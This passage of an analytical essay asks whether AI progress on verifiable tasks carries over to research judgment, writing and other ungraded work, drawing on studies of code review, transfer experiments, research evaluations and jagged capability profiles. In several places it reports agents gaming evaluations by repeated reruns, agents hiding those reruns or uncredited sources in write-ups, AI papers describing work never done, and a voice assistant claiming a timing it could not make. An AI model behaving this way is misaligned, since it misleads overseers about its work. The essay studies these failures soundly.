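*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If code increases 2.8 times and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by at most 26%. This result doesn't depend on the code being bad, so a small rise in releases doesn't by itself show a proxy gap.

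It doesn't rule one out either, because poor code takes longer to review. Releases also vary in size. If developers now put more features into each one, the number of releases understates the growth in finished work.

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of demand in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracts hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or good apps may be slow to find an audience, and the data are consistent with both. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use and infers quality only from ratings and downloads.

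### One company's pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

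AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with that developer's earlier output, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given month, and estimated that AI raised output by 46%. Two other, more cautious methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, though they argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with experience.

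He et al. found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this one invites people to split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than pull requests as a whole. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired faults that AI had introduced, but the data can't show whether they did.

The company merged 91% of pull requests before the mandate and 85% at the end, far more than the share of test-passing patches that METR's maintainers would have accepted. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a developer at the company could correct an agent's work before submitting it and revise it after a review, while METR's models could do neither. Much of the company's code was also newer than the mature projects METR's maintainers work on. AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones,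 where the effect was not statistically significant.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the total number of pull requests grew, so a flat share still means more reversals. He and colleagues also acknowledge that neither measure captures undetected defects, service failures or code that becomes harder to maintain.

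Reviewing changed while these rates stayed steady. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. METR could check automatic grading against maintainers' decisions because people had read the code, but by April 2026 nearly a third of this company's pull requests had no human reviewer.

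## How much of the gain reaches work without an automatic grader

Unit tests establish that code runs, though they miss much of what makes it usable. No program can make even a comparably basic check of a choice of research question, advice to a client or an essay. The size of the composition gap depends on how much models have improved at such work.

### Anthropic's claim and Toby Ord's reply

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that AI is already speeding up its own development. Anthropic considers a stall in progress unlikely because every capability it can measure "has so far followed the same curve". These capabilities include skills that feel "squishier", such as writing good code and succeeding at open-ended tasks.

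Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, replied that AI is improving most on verifiable tasks and that less of the improvement transfers to other tasks, where performance may level off lower. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview with him, he thinks that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that the possibility is credible enough to prepare for.

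The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If one skill rises from 20 to 80 and another from 20 to 40, someone looking only at the direction could call that the same curve. Ord's claim is about how fast and how far each skill rises. The part about a lower plateau is hard to test for now, since Anthropic has not yet seen any of its curves start to flatten.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code, its programming agent, had a 76% success rate in May 2026 on the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges the sessions and counts one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic calls a task open-ended if the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like, but such a task can still have an answer that is easy to check. In Anthropic's own example, an upgrade was crashing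 tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. Engineers could check that fix by seeing whether the jobs stopped crashing.

Anthropic relies on staff opinion to judge code quality. Many employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the following spring, though not all employees agree. METR's maintainers also saw code quality improve in the newest Claude model they reviewed. But staff impressions from two dates half a year apart are not enough to draw a curve, so progress in code quality can't be compared with the curve for mathematics.

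Anthropic also tested research judgment, using 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Models saw only what came before each moment and suggested what to do next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then chose between that suggestion and what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Every model faced the same moments, so the rise is good evidence of improvement. But the win rates are not good evidence of how models compare with researchers overall, because Anthropic deliberately picked the researchers' mistakes. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

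By contrast, some tasks have a fixed goal and a result that a program can time. On one such task, making a small training program run faster, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold eleven months later. The two measures have no common scale, so we can't say how much faster this progress is than 13 points of judgment in five months, though it looks much faster. Anthropic also warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room the original code left for improvement.

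Part of the dispute is about which tasks count as open-ended. In Anthropic's leading example, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000, and designed all their own experiments. Yet people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classifies the same project as an automatically verifiable task, because a program scored the outcome. By that definition, the project is evidence about the kind of work on which everyone already agrees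 that models are improving quickly.

### Training on mathematics and testing on other tasks

A controlled experiment can test Ord's claim about transfer more directly by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They trained one copy with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They trained two other copies to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, one from solutions with extended reasoning and one from solutions without it. They tested the models on four mathematics benchmarks, four benchmarks of other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine), and four that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation.

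These are the average scores, recalculated from the individual benchmarks because the paper's printed average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning doesn't match the four scores behind it:

| Tests | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, with reasoning | Imitation, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
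| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

Imitation badly damaged performance on the tests that need little reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved it. Huan and colleagues saw a similar contrast among more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. For most of the models that were good at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other domains, but they carried over much more consistently for models trained with reinforcement learning.

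Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model less because it trains on the model's own attempts. Measurements of the models' internal activity mostly support this. On mathematics, the reinforcement-learning copy had shifted by 8.5 units from the original, and the two imitation copies by about 20. But on the tests that need little reasoning, it had shifted by 36.9, almost as far as the copy that imitated extended reasoning (38.2), whose scores collapsed, so the size of the shift is evidently not the whole explanation.

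The table also shows that gains shrink as tasks become less like mathematics. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average by 26 points on mathematics, 21 on other reasoning and 8 on the remaining tests. The last two figures probably overstate the transfer. On ACPBench, the planning benchmark, the original model scored 10.7% and the trained one 65.4%. But the copy that imitated solutions without extended reasoning scored 69.3%, although it had hardly improved at mathematics. Its gain on planning therefore didn't come from better mathematics, and it may have learned little more than how to give an answer the grader could read. Leaving out ACPBench cuts the gain on other reasoning to 9.5 points. CoQA, a test of conversational questions, also had a very low starting score (10.0%), and leaving it out cuts the gain on the remaining tests to 4 points.

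Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index:

transferability = average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain on mathematics × 100.

A relative gain is the increase divided by the starting score, so a test on which the original model scored very low can dominate the average. The published index for reinforcement learning is 79.6 for other reasoning and 29.3 for tests that need little reasoning. Without ACPBench and CoQA, these fall to about 15 and 5. The highest published index in the experiment, 741.5, is for the copy trained to imitate solutions without extended reasoning, largely because its gain in mathematics was small.

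The remaining gains still show that RLVR can improve a model on tasks it did not practise. After training only on mathematics, the model went from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA and from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from accurate grading, because Qwen models have improved under random rewards and the experiment did not train a copy on random rewards for comparison.

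The main limitation for Ord's argument is that a program can grade all 12 benchmarks. The experiment shows that gains spread from one gradable task to another, but it didn't test the model's prose or advice. Its only instruction-following test was IFEval, on which the model's score rose from 69.2% to 70.0%.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a wider set of experiments on two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, using training problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Training on other domains readily improved the models' performance in mathematics, code and science, the three domains that models see most often in pretraining. This suggests that some of the transfer comes from bringing out abilities that a model already has. If so, writing and advice might benefit too, since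 pretraining text contains plenty of both, but the experiments covered only reasoning.

In the same experiments, selecting training problems by difficulty improved results within a domain but harmed transfer to other domains. Laboratories specify the difficulty of the tasks they buy, so if this holds for much larger models, they could be narrowing the gains.

### Two papers that the original researchers rejected

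Research is a useful place to look for the limits of transfer, because developers very much want to automate it and much of it has no automatic grader. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to avoid both narrow scored tasks and ordinary peer review, which they consider too unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted.

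Their alternative, which they call a shadow evaluation, works like this:

1. Researchers who have written a good but still unpublished paper state its central question.
2. An AI agent gets the question, but not the paper, and tries to answer it.
3. The researchers review the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues ran two such evaluations with Claude Opus 4.8, using papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional credit for experiments, and full internet access.

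The agents did all the engineering without human help. They set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. The reviewers gave those papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The papers scored best on originality, with 3 and 2 out of 4, and the directions the agents first proposed closely resembled those of the original researchers. But the agents then tested them on small or artificial datasets, got negative results, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. David Africa, one of the reviewers, calls the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand" in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

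The agents had no automatic grader, but they did have other feedback, which was noisy and which they used badly. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of redesigning the study. According to R&D World, they also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools. They spent less than half of their money, and one stopped seven hours before its deadline.

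Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach. No human team worked under the same six-day limit, but the agents left time and money unused, so the limit is unlikely to explain the result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one evaluation with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, to test whether the choice of model or software explained the result, and nearly all of the same failures appeared.

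In an essay on the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team say they expect quick near-term progress wherever there are verifiable signals, such as in making existing systems run faster. This agrees with Ord, but it is a forecast. The experiment tested only one generation of models, so it measured how good they were and not how fast they were improving. The team also acknowledges that it is known for a particular position in this debate.

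### Rediscovering a training method

InnovationEval, from Epoch AI, is a closer test of whether agents can come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task, in which agents had to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing one. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

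Fable 5 found no method that helped. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. It achieved 15% when compared at similar training times and credited only for the parts that the rules allowed. Even that improvement seems to have come from combining techniques Sol had already learned.

Both agents also repeated training runs with almost no changes, which made it more likely that they would get a high score by luck. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

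This result doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. The agents did badly at original research, as Ord would expect. But InnovationEval has a numerical score, so the lack of a grader can't be the whole reason. Unlike in competition mathematics, each experiment is slow and expensive, and random variation can hide a small improvement. People still had to read the agents' records to interpret the score and discover that the reruns were worthless and the methods weren't new.

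Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they also fell short of its results, so originality wasn't the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it presented without mentioning the source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 couldn't match the original even when given the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude from the test, which so far covers a single invention, that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. They add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

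Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also found misleading write-ups in a test reported by Inc. Russia. Nine AI systems each worked on 15 open scientific problems set by specialists from American national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed a check of scientific honesty, most often because they described work the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine systems tested, and it ranked first. Scientists who checked its verdicts agreed with all of them on the direction of the research, but with only about two-thirds on scientific quality. That agreement is too low to trust a close ranking, though the judge's errors alone are unlikely to explain a failure rate of 84%.

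### Research taste with a scoreboard

The best evidence that judgment is improving quickly comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which separates judgment from programming by dividing research between two agents. The Researcher, the model being tested, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The Coder, which is always the same Claude model, writes and runs the code. Human experts also took the Researcher's role under the same conditions and with the same Coder, so neither people nor models could gain an advantage by being better programmers.

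The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resistant to hostile prompts. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured a model's taste by how much computing it saved:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ hours the model needed to reach the same score.

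If the expert took 40 hours and the model reached the same result in 20 hours, the multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts. An automatic auditor flagged no reward hacking in the leading models' final submissions.

This result is significant evidence that models are getting better at deciding what to try, as well as at producing answers. Choosing experiments is a large part of what researchers mean by taste, and two years earlier no model came close to the experts at it.

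But it doesn't reach the work Ord has in mind. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback, and fixed the research problem in advance. The Researcher sees a validation score after every submission and can use it to plan the next one. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and their judgment failed there. The two results suggest that models have become very good at choosing experiments when they can see a score, but are much weaker when they have to judge their progress without one. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ in many other ways and TasteVal's best model is newer than the ones in the shadow evaluations.

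### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Company records cover a wider range of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

If verifiability were the main thing that determined success, the rates for different kinds of task should follow it. They don't do so neatly. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the widest selection of the figures:

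| Type of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents have the lowest success rate on code for serving models, even though this should be among the easiest work to check, since the test is whether the code runs correctly and fast enough. They do well at answering technical questions, which often have no automatic grader. Length and complexity probably matter more than verifiability here. A question may take minutes to answer, while a change to a serving system can affect many connected parts. The figures measure how well agents do now, and agents may still be improving quickly at tasks with low success rates.

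OpenAI's staff think judgment is the agents' largest remaining weakness. They consider themselves better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. None of these tasks has an obvious automatic grader, so the staff's view fits Ord's, though they are judging their own advantage.

OpenAI researchers' accounts of where their ideas come from point to some change. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (Infobae, 2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said that his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification.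 Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea for both models. These are only a few recollections about two models, but they are the kind of early change we would expect if the models' judgment were improving as their other skills have, but later.

### Why the rates cannot yet be compared

Deciding between Anthropic and Ord requires comparing how fast soft skills and verifiable skills are improving. The evidence so far mostly shows that models are currently worse at soft skills. This could be because soft skills are improving more slowly, or because they are improving at the same rate but started later. Anthropic suggests the second explanation when it points out that models once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, and then became good at both.

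The most basic obstacle to measuring this gain is the time grading takes. A program can mark millions of attempts at a mathematics problem, but reading the logs of a few runs in the shadow evaluations took more than a hundred hours. This is why such studies cover only two papers or one invention, and why few of them have tested a series of older models. Without results for older models on the same tasks, researchers can't calculate a rate of improvement.

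Benchmarks built from paid work, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, use human graders to cover a wider range of work than automatic grading allows. In February 2026, Epoch AI concluded that progress on benchmarks of economic value will correlate with usefulness, but that their tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. The purpose of each freelance project or office document is set in advance, so these benchmarks leave out much of the judgment that OpenAI's researchers say the agents lack.

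Even with a good series of results, the choice of scale can determine whether progress appears to have accelerated. In one set of TasteVal runs, the leading models' taste has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by the compute multiplier, compared with every 14 months before. In the same runs, it has doubled every 14.6 months throughout when measured by the final score relative to the expert's.

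The two measures can diverge because research tends to have diminishing returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert scores 0.90 after 10 hours, 0.95 after 20 and 1.00 after 40, and that a model is 0.05 ahead at each point. The model reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, so its compute multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 5% better than the expert's. The compute multiplier is more useful for judging how fast AI can advance research, and the final score for judging how good the results are.

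OpenAI's figures have the same ambiguity. Its agents' success rate rose by about the same amount on both sets of tasks, 23 percentage points on the shorter ones and 22 on the longer ones. As a ratio, the longer tasks improved more, because their success rate rose 2.7-fold while the rate on the shorter tasks doubled. Measured by failures, the shorter tasks improved more, with failures down 30% compared with 25%. If the choice of measure changes which of two kinds of programming and research task improved more, it will matter even more in a comparison between mathematics and advice.

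The mix of tasks can also change, and OpenAI warns that part of the improvement it reports may reflect what researchers chose to delegate. If people learn which tasks agents handle well and hand over more of those, the success rate rises without any change in the model. If they instead delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, the rate understates progress. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping its tasks fixed, but developers can then train for those tasks.

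They may already be doing so for work that used to have no automatic grader. Vendors sell office tasks with graders attached, and open recipes such as *Rufus-Air* have a model score conversations against written criteria and use the scores as rewards. Such training can be useful. CALIF, for example, improved models on most measures in three benchmarks with detailed criteria. But it makes later evidence harder to interpret, because a higher score for advice or writing could come from broad transfer, as Anthropic's view implies, or from practice on criteria much like those in the test. Telling these two explanations apart would take models with a known training history and people who judge the results without using the same criteria.

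## Uneven capability profiles and their causes

If models improve more slowly at work without an automatic grader, their abilities will become uneven. Researchers call a model's profile jagged when it is very strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that in March 2026 the best model still misread about half the clock faces in a test on which people score 90%. A program can easily check a time of day, so the popular explanation that jagged profiles come from differences in verifiability does not easily account for the clock errors.

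### Jagged compared with what

The term goes back to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that how hard a task seemed to people did not indicate whether AI could do it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures jaggedness by comparing models with a human population, because people's abilities are uneven too. A model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as that population counts as smooth, even if it is worse at everything by the same margin.

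For each task, the measurement starts with

*z* = (model's score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of human scores.

Morris and colleagues limit *z* to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one vastly superhuman ability doesn't outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the model's *z* values across all tasks. Their worked example uses the AIME and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1.

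| Model | *z* on AIME 2025 | *z* on ARC-AGI-1 | Average *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between their *z* values. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests but much more on the puzzles, so its profile became smoother.

Part of that smoothing comes from the tests. The AIME has 15 questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro already averaged 13.2, so its successor had little room to improve. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have *z* values of 2.50 and 1.57 and a *J* of 0.47, however far apart its real abilities were. *J* also depends on the choice of tasks. If the profile contained three mathematics tests with the same *z* instead of one, Gemini 2.5 Pro's *J* would fall from 1.50 to 1.30. The baselines also differ, since only the mathematics baseline comes from an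 expert group. Morris and colleagues present the example only to illustrate the method.

Other comparisons give different results. Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software compare a model with other models at the same general level, so they can't reveal a weakness that all models share. A comparison based on economic value would weight each task by that value, whereas *J* gives clock reading and legal advice equal weight. Morris and colleagues suggest three kinds of task list: cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as writing, and the tasks for which people actually use AI. The list based on use comes closest to economic value, but it could hide weaknesses, because people seldom give a model work they know it does badly.

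### The argument from verifiability

Written out in full, the usual explanation has four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning has produced most of the recent gains in ability.
2. Reinforcement learning needs a grader.
3. Good automatic graders exist in only a few domains.
4. Training in those domains does little for the others.

If all four are true, abilities should rise fastest where graders exist.

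In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner credits reinforcement learning with the rapid progress in mathematics and code. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's progress on the AIME is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can produce large gains in mathematics. RLVR may explain why the peaks are now in mathematics and code, but it can't be the origin of jaggedness, which predates it. Morris and colleagues cite research on GPT-3, which in 2020 handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Arithmetic was a weak spot even though it is about as easy to grade as a task can be. Toner's first example is similar. The leading models of 2024 answered about half of GPQA's science questions but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. One of them was GPT-4o, which had no RLVR training.

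The reward in reinforcement learning doesn't have to come from a program. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, says that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and imagines a council of language models judging writing. Such judges make errors that models can learn to exploit during training, so good graders are still scarce. The market for graded office tasks shows that this shortage is shrinking, and any unevenness in capabilities that it causes may shrink too.

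The premise that transfer is limited is at least partly right, since Huan and colleagues found that gains from training on mathematics shrank on less similar tasks. But models also gain some abilities that nobody trained them for. Stanford HAI describes tests in which Veo 3, a Google video generator, solved mazes and simulated floating objects, though its developers had trained it to do neither. Specialized systems were still better at most such tasks. The lack of a grader therefore slows only one of the ways a model can improve at a task.

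Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that a certain kind of gain requires a grader, not that a grader guarantees it. A model that fails at an easily graded task is therefore not a counterexample, but such failures mean that verifiability alone can't predict where a model will be strong.

### Toner's case for lasting unevenness

Toner, who works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI may keep improving while remaining bad at important things. She gives four reasons, one of which is verifiability. Nobody has a good reward signal for business strategy, because a strategy can take years to succeed or fail. Nor is there a good one for planning a child's summer around camps, dates, reviews and friends, even though this takes no great intellect.

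Toner's next reason is that tasks differ in how much of their context a model can be given. A codebase is text, so a developer can give a model all of it. One of her colleagues, who manages research grants, has to work with several awkward university websites and guidance documents that may be out of date, and has to know whom to call when something goes wrong. A program might well be able to check whether a payment went through, but a model would still fail at this job because nobody has written down what it needs to know.

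Toner also points to adversaries and the physical world as causes of uneven capability. An army can't use a model that hidden instructions on a web page could hijack, but a research team can, because nobody is trying to sabotage its work. Many jobs that look purely mental also depend on physical experience. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds that they don't quite work, and builds others. She doubts that a model without decades of such tinkering could match the senior scientist who used to advise him, even if all the advice came by phone.

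Robotics gives some support for the physical explanation. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks in RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects, but at only 12% of real household tasks. Real homes are physical and unpredictable, but they are also slow to reset and hard to grade automatically, and either difference could hold robots back. The two settings also use different tasks, which could explain part of the gap.

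Toner still thinks that AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things, but that the order in which abilities arrive will matter a great deal before then. She compares the transition to hot and cold fluids mixing, where the temperature eventually evens out but swirling hot and cold patches remain for a long time.

Toner's opponents expect the gaps to close sooner. Some think AI will soon be able to replace any remote worker, and others think automated AI research will fix the remaining weaknesses. Toner concedes that they may be right. Some of her own examples have held up less well than others. One was a Gemini model that blamed software bugs when it failed to click buttons in an online shop. According to Stanford HAI, the best score on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose in 2025 from about 12% to 66.3%, within 6 points of human performance. Particular weaknesses can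 evidently disappear quickly, so capabilities will stay uneven only if other weaknesses remain or people discover new ones as they give models harder work.

### What laboratories choose to train

In 2025 Karpathy explained models' uneven abilities mainly by how verifiable tasks are. By April 2026 he had added developers' priorities, describing the pattern as some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He says many tasks could have training environments but don't because the tasks have too little economic value.

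Karpathy's main example is chess. He attributes much of the improvement in chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to OpenAI's decision to add a large amount of chess data to pretraining, though many people took the improvement as a sign of greater general ability. If he is right, this is good evidence that a lab's attention affects which capabilities improve, but it isn't evidence that RLVR does, because pretraining involves no grader.

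The summary Karpathy posted with the talk contains a longer formula, in which a spike in ability is roughly verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. He had a language model write the summary, and the formula doesn't appear in the transcript. It also double-counts economic value, which improves a model only by giving developers a reason to focus training on a task and collect data for it, both of which are already included.

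The claim that models are good at what labs care about is hard to test because it can explain any result after the fact. Someone can always attribute a model's strengths to its developer's training and its weaknesses to a lack of effort. Outsiders can rarely check, since labs keep their training environments secret. A fair test would use independent evidence of what labs were buying, such as vendors' orders, to predict which scores would rise next.

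Some everyday failures fit Karpathy's account. In February 2026 people began asking models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to get there too, but R&D World reports that when the company Opper asked 53 models once each, 42 said to walk. A program could grade the answer by looking for one word, but few customers would pay for a model that is good at this question. R&D World also cites a preprint that tested six open models and found that the short distance influenced their answers between 8.7 and 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car. IBM's commentary attributes the failures to ambiguity in the question as well as weak reasoning.

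Other apparent examples of jaggedness come from comparing different products. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes Karpathy's observation that people who laugh at ChatGPT's free voice mode and people who pay for its best coding agent are talking past each other. Both impressions can be accurate, but they describe different models rather than one model's jagged profile. In another case, the voice mode claimed to have timed a run at 10 minutes and 12 seconds when only seconds had passed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had no tool for starting a timer. Training on timing would not have fixed that without the tool, though a better model would have admitted that it couldn't time the run.

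### Reading clocks

ClockBench has 180 clock designs and asks four questions about each: what time it shows, what time it would be after adding or subtracting an interval, what happens if one hand rotates by a given angle, and what time it is in another part of the world. Its creator, Alek Safar, keeps the full set private. At its launch in 2025, the best model scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people. Stanford HAI's summary gives 50.1%, but 50.6% is probably correct because it matches a whole number of clocks (91 of 180). When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

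These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (November 2026), a paper on drawing clocks, used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to read the generated clocks, alongside a specialized program and human annotators. That suggests some confidence in newer models, but it doesn't show how they would score on ClockBench.

General weakness doesn't explain the poor results. Claude Opus 4.6 read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly, even though in March 2026 it led the Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. Reasoning doesn't explain them either. An earlier leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* includes two models in both quick-answering and long-reasoning versions.

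| Model | Quick version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 39.4% | 14.4% |

The reasoning versions performed much worse. Training on text problems may have failed to improve vision, or even harmed it, but other differences between the versions may also explain the gap. Reasoning does not necessarily hurt performance, since GPT-5.4 ranked first in a high-reasoning setting.

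Pretraining data is one likely cause. The November paper found that several image generators tend to draw clocks showing 10:10, whatever time the prompt requests. That time appeared on 48% of the readable clocks from Flux.2 and 47% of those from Google's Nano Banana. If most clocks in a model's training data show 10:10, the model has few examples of other times to learn from. However, the paper's finding is about models that draw clocks, and models that read them may have been trained on different images.

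Training on more clock images may not be enough to teach models to read clocks. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which models trained on 5,000 synthetic clock images improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs, distorted dials or thin hands. Confusing the hour and minute hands also made the models worse at judging where the hands pointed.

In *State Beyond Appearance*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute models' trouble reading clocks to the way they represent images. They made pictures of clocks showing the same time under different lighting and from different angles, and pictures of clocks showing nearly identical times under similar conditions. In an open model, the internal representations of clocks showing the same time did not cluster reliably, and those of 12:00 and 12:01 were hard to tell apart. The model seemed to organize the pictures more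 by how they looked than by the time they showed.

Their remedy was further training in several stages. One stage taught the model to place similar times close together. Another used reinforcement learning with a reward that grows as the answer approaches the right time, instead of the usual pass-or-fail mark. The trained model became more robust to changes in angle and lighting, and did better on an outside benchmark of real images. Both explanations could therefore be true: clock reading may be hard for current models because of how they process images, and developers may not have made much effort to overcome that difficulty.

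### ARC-AGI-3

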